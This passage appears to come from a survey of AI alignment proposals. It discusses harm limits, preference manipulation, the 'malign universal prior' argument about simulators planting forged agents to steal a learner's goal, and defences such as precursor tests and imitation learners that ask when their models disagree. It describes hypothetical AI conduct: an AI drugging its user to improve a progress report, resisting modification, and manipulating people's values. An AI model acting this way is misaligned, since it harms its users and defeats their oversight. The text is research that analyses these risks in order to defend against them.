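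average shortfall over all hypotheses ≤ ε, where ε is a small number

Suppose a plan would raise the value from 0.5 to 0.9 under one hypothesis and lower it from 0.5 to 0.3 under another, equally likely one. The plan gains 0.1 on average, so an agent that maximises expected value would adopt it. But the average shortfall counts only losses, so it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and a limit of 0.01 on that shortfall would rule the plan out.

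The AI can always meet the limit by handing control back to the user. To show that the AI could also be useful, Kosoy described a protocol in which the user regularly reports how likely they are to succeed at a task, and by when. For a short time, the AI chooses among actions the user might plausibly have taken, favouring those that should lead to the best report. Then it checks the new report and repeats the process.

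The danger is an action that improves the report without improving anything else, such as drugging the user. Suppose the user alone has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing something like this in the next hour. If the AI picks from the best 5 per cent of the user's likely behaviour, the chance rises to at most 0.001/0.05, or 2 per cent. Short steps keep this risk small, because a user who expects to fail eventually seldom expects to fail within the next hour. Kosoy later wrote that this version wasn't entirely right and replaced it with another.

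A reader objected that such an AI could reach only situations that people recognise as good. In chess, many of the strongest moves look bad to human players. Kosoy accepted that the AI would play far better than its user but worse than an unrestricted program, so it might lose to an AI without such limits.

The principle would also make an AI more willing to accept correction. The AI could resist a modification only if it was confident that resisting would do no harm, and expecting a benefit wouldn't be enough. But the AI's information about the user has to be reliable, even if it is incomplete. If the AI has mistaken someone else for its user, it will measure harm by that person's beliefs.

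Kosoy suggested adding the principle to PreDCA to prevent catastrophic mistakes made out of ignorance. But in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she later listed as one advantage of the protocol that it doesn't constrain the AI's knowledge, its methods or the size of its impact. A limit on harm would give up part of that advantage, which seems worth doing while so many steps of the protocol remain unproved.

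### Whether the agent could cause extinction

Hibbard sets no comparable limit. He relies on his argument that people would rate extinction so low that the agent would never cause it, and he extends this argument to anything a large majority of people would abhor.

Besides accepting small risks of extinction for the sake of expected utility, the agent could cause extinction without foreseeing it. For example, it might release a microbe to break down plastic, expecting to please people, and fail to predict that the microbe would kill everyone because nothing in the record resembles such a release.

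The discount γ can undermine the argument too. Hibbard says only that it should be close to 1, but how close it needs to be depends on how often the agent acts. If the agent acts once a second and γ is 0.999999, everything that happens more than a year from now gets about 2 parts in 100 trillion of the total weight. The agent would then accept certain extinction a year from now in exchange for a tiny improvement today. Designers who noticed this problem could easily avoid it by choosing a larger γ.

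The closed list leaves another gap, because if dead members count as 0, extinction doesn't lower the agent's utility once everyone on the list has died. The argument also depends entirely on using people's values from the reference time, since people the agent had altered might welcome the end of humanity.

A narrower version of the argument is still useful. An agent with an accurate model, negligible discounting and ratings from the reference time won't choose a plan that it expects to end humanity if it has a clearly better one.

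### Lock-in, and preferences that AI shapes

A powerful agent that never accepts new values could permanently lock in the values of one time or one person. Martín Soto raised this worry about PreDCA. Soto thought that even if the user wanted to leave the big decisions to future people, the inferred utility function would be full of messy detail. The protocol might fail to separate values that nearly everyone shares from the quirks of one civilisation, and some of those quirks could have terrible consequences at scale.

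Kosoy replied that she doesn't consider lock-in a meaningful concern. As Soto understood her position, she wants an AI to maximise the preferences she has now. The AI will protect a long future in which people debate and revise their values if her preferences include one, and if they don't, she has no reason to want it. Soto pointed out that many effective altruists would disagree, because they value humanity's long-term potential whatever anyone's present preferences are, but Kosoy thinks most of them are confused about ethics.

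Her reply works for a user whose values the AI has inferred correctly. It doesn't help when the AI has mistaken quirks the user would disown for values, and it gives other people no reason to be satisfied when the AI puts the user's preferences ahead of theirs.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) questions whether there are settled preferences to lock in, and argues that people form preferences partly by acting, choosing and answering questions. People often come to like an option more after choosing it, and many favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate but not when they hear the equivalent death rate. AI systems already take part in this process. In a Facebook experiment with 689,003 users, changing which posts people saw changed the emotions they expressed. If asking Anna for a rating helps create her preference, her values at the reference time depend partly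 on how the agent asks.

Kanwal and Tran build on a 2024 model by Micah Carroll and colleagues that treats a person's reward function as part of the world, so an AI's actions can change it. In this model, each training method favours the person's preferences at a different time. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the early preferences shown in demonstrations, while training on human feedback favours the preferences the person has after the interaction.

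One way to avoid choosing a moment is to allow only policies that do at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person might have. Suppose an AI could introduce a solitary person to a choir. Their life would then rate 0.4 instead of 0.5 by their present values, but 0.9 instead of 0.5 by the values they would acquire. The rule forbids the introduction. Inaction always passes, so Kanwal and Tran expect that an AI following the rule would often do nothing.

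They would instead let AI influence people within limits. In their sketch, the AI maximises an estimate of a person's wellbeing over time, subject to several constraints. One limits how much conflict the AI may create between the person's immediate wants and deeper commitments. Another limits how much the person may regret the course of events, judged by the preferences they have at the end.

This second constraint would let the agent introduce the singer to the choir, but it would also let it alter Anna, because she will have no regrets once she rates her poor future 1.0. Kanwal and Tran want a separate limit on manipulation to rule this out. Someone would have to set that limit before the agent starts and decide which changes to a person count as manipulation and which as learning.

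## False hypotheses that put a forged agent in the human's place

An agent that never manipulates its user can still end up with the wrong goal if it identifies the wrong person in its model. A program that predicts the camera's frames might contain the real user, a shortcut that stands in for them, or an impostor planted by others who want to control what the agent does.

Paul Christiano described how this could happen in a 2016 blog post, and Mark Xu developed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). They argue that the universal prior is "malign" because much of its weight may go to programs containing agents who predict our data well in order to mislead us later.

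### How a false world can be the shorter program

Very short programs can produce complicated worlds. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Xu estimates that a program for it would take about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, including a starting pattern that could give rise to intelligent life and an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals. Other worlds of this kind might take from 10 to 1,000 bytes. The universal prior doesn't penalise slow programs, so a program can run for as long as intelligent life takes to evolve.

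Suppose a civilisation in such a world discovers the simple rules it lives under. Its scientists could reason that their world is among the hypotheses of anyone who uses the universal prior, and that whatever they write in the cell the program reads becomes that hypothesis's prediction. To gain influence, they simulate other worlds and look for learners whose predictions will guide important decisions. They write out the data such a learner has received so far, then a continuation that suits them. If the decision is which program to run next, they might get us to write them into our universe.

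A program that predicts one world by simulating another can be shorter than one that simulates the right world directly. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. Python's exec command runs any text in quotation marks as code, and letters inside quotation marks don't need to be repeated. Typing exec takes 40 characters, but everything after it has its normal length, so the shortest version of nearly every program starts with exec.

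For a machine with a camera, the saving comes from the bridge rule, which locates the camera and translates physics into pixels. The true hypothesis has to spell this rule out. The simulators can find the camera by their own intelligence, so their program needs only an instruction for reading their output, and they will write wherever is easiest to describe. With invented numbers, in bits:

| | True world | Simulators' world |
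|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 400 | 420 |
| Bridge rule or output channel | 300 | 100 |
| Share of output spent on this machine | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 700 | 580 |

The third row accounts for the simulators' choice among many possible targets. If they choose at random and pick this machine with probability 1/2⁶⁰, the false hypothesis's lead falls by 60 bits to 120 bits, which still gives it about 10³⁶ times the weight of the true one. The frames recorded so far don't reduce this lead, because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

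The lead would disappear only if the simulators' share of output for this machine fell to 1/2¹⁸⁰. They can keep the share higher by ignoring most of the universe. A bridge rule has to distinguish this camera from clouds of dust and the insides of stars, while the simulators consider only data that someone will use for an important decision. Xu guesses that they would care about between one universe in a million and one in a billion, and about one decision in a thousand. Ignoring the rest would save them 30 to 40 bits. So a lead of 120 bits also requires the translation from physics to pixels to be very long, which Kosoy and Appel think it is.

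### A perfect prediction and a stolen goal

In Christiano's version, the simulators eventually have to predict something false. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case in which people ask a learner to predict what someone will write after thinking in a sealed room for a year, so that they can use the answer now. Simulators who had matched all the earlier data could supply their own answer, and nobody could check it until the year was over.

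Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then lies need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because it contains only the rules of a world. The people who evolve in that world decide for themselves to predict accurately until the right moment to lie.

The two-stage design gives the simulators an easier opportunity, because the second stage looks for a person inside the hypothesis, and they can exploit this without predicting anything false. Suppose their version of the room contains an actor who shivers, puts on a jumper and complains about the draught exactly when the real person does. The actor does this only to pass for the user, and wants the machine to cover the Earth with monuments to the simulators. The second-stage agent finds the actor, infers the actor's goal and starts building the monuments. When the real person objects, the actor objects too, so the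 predicted frames still match and the hypothesis keeps its weight.

The machine builds the monuments even if the simulators don't exist, because it gives weight to a hypothesis in which they do.

Kosoy's protocol examines an agent's whole program, so it could discover what the actor really wants and serve that goal. Hibbard's agent would ask the actor to rate possible futures and receive whatever ratings the simulators preferred. His 2012 learner is also more exposed to the false hypothesis. Its prior penalises length twice as heavily, which doubles that hypothesis's lead to 240 bits, and it keeps only the winning program. His limit on memory doesn't obviously exclude the simulators, since a short program can set aside an enormous array.

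A forger could also work inside the real world. Kosoy's AI reconstructs what its user did before the AI started, so someone could mislead it by forging photographs, rearranging the user's house and destroying records. When a reader raised this, Martín Soto replied that a capable AI would notice the traces that tampering leaves, and that an AI unable to reconstruct the past would probably be too weak to be dangerous. The reader asked whether anyone could bound how much evidence survives, but nobody in the discussion had such a bound.

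### How seriously to take the argument

Nobody can compute the universal prior, and the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, thinks this undermines the attack. Simulators who live inside a computer program could influence the exact prior, but they can't predict it because they can't simulate a world where someone uses it. They could predict a practical substitute by simulating people who use it, but they couldn't influence it. A practical method has to favour fast programs, and the simulators' world is slow because life has to evolve in it first.

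One reader answered that influence doesn't require a full simulation. An expert on a government panel can guess how ministers will weigh the panel's advice without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist had granted that the simulators might find such a shortcut, but pointed out that the whole argument depends on one and that the argument's defenders had not addressed this.

Critics of Christiano's post also object that nothing inside a simulated world shows its inhabitants which part of it the program reads. In one simple kind of program, with ten internal states, the rules for output could take 3⁸⁰ forms. Simulators who had to guess would be right with probability 1/3⁸⁰, which would add about 127 bits to the false hypothesis in the example. Its total would then be 707 bits, 7 more than the true one. Christiano replies that the simulators could send signals through many possible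 channels at once. He thinks far more output rules would pick up such signals than would happen to read one particular camera on Earth, whose makers knew nothing about the underlying program. He may be right, but nobody has measured either quantity.

A program could also concentrate on data that people use for important decisions without containing any simulators. In a discussion with Christiano, one critic roughly estimated that this direct program would need 30 bits, compared with 96 for the route through simulators. The 96 bits comprised 18 for a world where agents evolve, 18 for output that starts late enough, 40 for guessing the channel, 15 for deciding to imitate such data and 5 for deciding to deceive. Christiano thought the estimates for the two decisions, which together imply a chance of about one in a million, were surprisingly pessimistic about the simulators' interest. The critic's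 range for guessing the channel ran from 18 to 150 bits, so the estimates can't settle which program would win.

Cole Wyeth used to think that if ideal reasoners would conclude that we are probably in a simulation, we should believe it. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth argues instead that the universal prior contains a mistake that simulators might exploit. The prior doesn't account for the fact that any learner studying our universe must be a physical part of it, so data from a robot's camera is as surprising as data from inside a star. The simulators look only for learners, so their hypothesis avoids the extra bits that the true hypothesis needs to pick out the camera's data.

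Even so, Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. The simulators' world has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a very late time may take many bits. Its inhabitants need vast computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. Their hypothesis should also lose weight as important moments pass without interference. If it predicts interference at half of these moments, it loses 1 bit at each normal one, and 120 of them would remove the lead. But simulators who only want to supply a forged user don't need to interfere, so this loss of weight doesn't protect a value learner from them. Theorems that limit a learner's total prediction error don't protect it either, because an actor who matches every frame causes no error.

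The lead also depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015) found in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky or adversarial choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Designers could choose a language in which our physics is short, much as Hibbard suggests building in functions for known physical processes. This may not help, because the simulators might live under the same physics. Wei Dai, quoted by Wyeth, describes simulators whose world differs from ours only in its starting conditions. Shortening the description of the laws would then shorten both hypotheses equally.

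A limit on running time would exclude worlds where life takes billions of years to evolve. One reader of Wyeth's post pointed out that it would usually exclude our own universe too, because simulating it from the beginning also takes an enormous amount of computing. The learner would be left with fast approximations, which are less likely to contain simulators but also less likely to contain a detailed model of the user.

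Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, keeps Christiano's conclusion but doesn't think it depends on the universal prior. Suppose people ask an AI whether their president will later approve of going to war with aliens or of giving in to them, and war would turn out better. The AI reasons that simulations of this moment far outnumber the real one, and that the simulators probably want people to give in and will show a happy president if they do. So it predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

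Matolcsi's remedy is to weigh each possibility by how much is at stake. If the AI thinks the odds of being in a simulation are 999 to 1, but its decision matters a million times as much in the real world, the real world counts about a thousand times as much as the simulation. This seems sensible for an agent that already knows what it values, but a second-stage agent doesn't, and the false hypothesis gives it a forged utility function that may place enormous value on the simulation. Matolcsi also doubts that any of this will matter in the near or intermediate term, since trusting an AI's predictions is risky for more ordinary reasons.

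These objections make a 120-bit lead for the simulators look speculative, but they don't show that the true hypothesis is ahead. A designer who relies on the second stage to find the right person would still want a defence that works if the simulators are ahead.

### Rejecting hypotheses with hostile precursors

Kosoy calls this kind of manipulation an acausal attack, because the simulators have no physical contact with the AI. Her first defence, in 2022, used the precursor test. Simulators who can switch off their simulation could have prevented the AI from running in it, so they count as precursors. If any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, the AI discards the hypothesis, however much weight it has.

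This relies on the classifier that nobody knows how to build, which would also have to be extremely reliable. Kosoy asked that it recognise a hostile precursor in most malign hypotheses, by weight. If the simulators lead the true hypothesis by 120 bits, a classifier that removes all but a millionth of their weight reduces the lead only to 100 bits. The classifier would have to miss less than one part in 10³⁶ of their weight for the true hypothesis to come out ahead.

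Soto expected the simulators to imitate humans as closely as the classifier required. He also pointed out that designers could give the AI only a computational description of a human mind, because a physical one would require knowing how each hypothesis represents matter. The simulators might even be human, if they were our distant descendants, and then no test for humanity would exclude them.

### Agreement between the user and the AI

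Kosoy's theory also removes the bridge rule, which gave the simulators their largest advantage. Without the bridge rule and the output channel, the true world in the example takes 400 bits and the simulators' world takes 420 + 60 = 480, so the true hypothesis is 80 bits shorter. But this depends on the two worlds being about equally simple. If the simulators' world took only 128 bits, like the one in the Game of Life, their hypothesis would total 128 + 60 = 188 bits and be 212 bits shorter than the true one. Soto likewise argued, without numbers, that some simulated worlds may have shorter laws than ours.

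Later in 2022, Kosoy suggested that a false hypothesis might do no harm even if the AI believed it. Her idea resembles a theorem by Robert Aumann, which says that two people who start with the same prior can't go on disagreeing once each one's beliefs are common knowledge. She conjectured that two agents will reach compatible beliefs if:

- they share a physical universe,
- each can see what the other sees,
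- neither has a special place in the universe,
- their priors are compatible,
- and, perhaps, their utility functions are similar.

She argues that a simulation able to fool the AI indefinitely must show the user responding to the AI in every detail, so it must include a detailed simulation of the user. That simulated user has as much reason as the AI to believe the simulation hypothesis. Even if both believed it, the AI would still find the right person and act on their behalf.

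This would deal with the actor in the room. To always act as the person would, the actor must predict the person's actions, which seems to require running the person's program. The bridge transform's output would then include the person as well as the actor.

The conjecture has no proof, and Kosoy left its exact assumptions for later work. She noticed that the last condition may make the conjecture circular. The AI is supposed to get its utility function from the user, so a theorem that applies only when their utility functions already match would be what she called a "useless tautology". She hoped that some mathematical treatment of self-reference would resolve this. The condition on priors also looks demanding. People don't weigh hypotheses by program length, and most give far less than 99 per cent probability to living in a simulation.

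### Simulators who come closer than the user

By this time, Kosoy no longer thought the classifier was necessary, because the test for a tight causal loop might replace it. Soto objected that the simulators control the physics of their simulation, so they could give themselves the tightest loop. They could slow the simulation down to read the AI's output before the simulated user does, and slightly vary what the AI sees according to their own behaviour.

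Kosoy replied that the AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't have exactly one user above the threshold, rather than picking the tightest loop. In the earlier example, where the threshold was 2 bits each way, a simulator with 8 bits each way would be a second user, so the AI would discard the hypothesis.

Soto then asked whether the simulators could push the real user below the threshold while staying above it themselves. Kosoy thought not, because the simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can observe, including the user's reactions to what the AI prints. Soto pointed out that the AI can't observe every detail of the user's brain, so the simulators could delay signals there. Kosoy answered that a slight delay would leave the user above the threshold. If it lowered the user's link to the camera from 3 bits to 2.8, for example, there would still be two users.

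Her reply seems right for a simulation that contains the user in full. She then raised a more serious problem: the simulation might contain only a version of the user too crude to register as an agent. The simulators would then be the only user. A crude version also takes less computation to run, and models that predict well often leave out what produces the behaviour, as the experiments with planetary orbits showed. The 2025 revision of the bridge transform could worsen the problem, since it may conclude from a coarse hypothesis that no agent is present.

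Kosoy suggested defining a "coarse grained agent" and letting such agents count as possible users. Alternatively, anything that imitates an agent well enough might itself be an agent with similar goals, which would remove the problem. She thought deciding between these possibilities would take more mathematics.

### Attackers in the learning procedure

All these defences assume an attacker has to be inside a hypothesis. Soto asked about attackers in the procedure that updates the hypotheses. A real AI can't check every program, so it will use shortcuts to decide which ones to examine. An optimiser that arose within those shortcuts could favour hypotheses that subtly misrepresent the user. Discarding suspicious hypotheses wouldn't remove it, because it isn't part of any of them.

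Kosoy replied that the AI will use an algorithm that researchers have proved, or at least have good reason to believe, converges on the right hypothesis with high probability. It won't rely on unexplained shortcuts. Convergence proofs exist for some simpler learning methods. To deal with programs that might attack the computer running them, she hopes to give the AI a prior under which most programs are harmless, so that it neither runs programs recklessly nor avoids computing altogether.

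Soto accepted this, but another reader objected that it assumes the solution to one of the hardest parts of the problem. Soto agreed that the proposal was "underwhelming" as it stood, because its central piece was missing.

Soto had also doubted that any algorithm could exclude every attack, given how many there might be. Kosoy compared the task to cryptography, where a protocol can resist all attacks as long as its assumptions hold. The comparison shows that defence can be possible even against a vast number of attacks. But a cryptographic proof starts from an exact statement of what an attacker can do, and Kosoy's arguments about simulators are still informal.

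### Asking when the leading models disagree

Another defence does come with proofs, though for a different task, imitation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system that learns to act as a particular person would and asks that person what to do when its best models of them disagree.

The system ranks its models by probability. It keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The system keeps the first two. It drops the third, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. For each action, it then takes the lowest probability that any remaining model gives:

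| | Shut the window | Open the window |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The lowest figures add up to 0.8, so the system shuts the window with probability 0.5, opens it with probability 0.3 and asks the person with the remaining probability, 0.2. If a malign model predicts that the person would certainly unlock the front door for a stranger, and an honest one predicts that they never would, the lowest figure is 0, so the system can't unlock the door without asking.

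Cohen and colleagues proved that the system asks less and less often. They also proved an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout. The proofs cover environments that never restart, where a mistake may be permanent. The proofs assume that the person's true policy is among the models, and the guarantees hold with high probability if α is small enough.

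In a toy example, the system chose restaurants for a travel agency's clients, who left if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It began with about half a million possible models of the agent whose choices it was imitating. Over 32,768 time steps, about three in eight of which brought a request, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

Choosing α is harder if simulators are much more probable than the true model. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior probability. In the toy example, that probability was about two in a million and α was 10⁻¹⁴. If simulators had a 120-bit lead, α would have to be below 10⁻³⁶. Lowering α makes the system keep more models, which can only increase the chance that the models disagree and the system has to ask.

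The method protects against forged agents because an imitator uses only a model's predictions of what the person will do. A forged agent that always behaves like the person is harmless to the imitator, whatever the agent's hidden goals are. If the agent ever departs from the person's behaviour, the accurate model gives a different prediction and the system asks the person.

A second-stage agent would lose this protection, because it acts on the goal behind the behaviour. It could carry out only plans that were acceptable under all its leading hypotheses, and consult the user about the others. But the true hypothesis and the forged one would both predict that the user would say no to the monuments, so that answer wouldn't help the agent tell them apart. The agent would have to keep asking for as long as both remained leading hypotheses.
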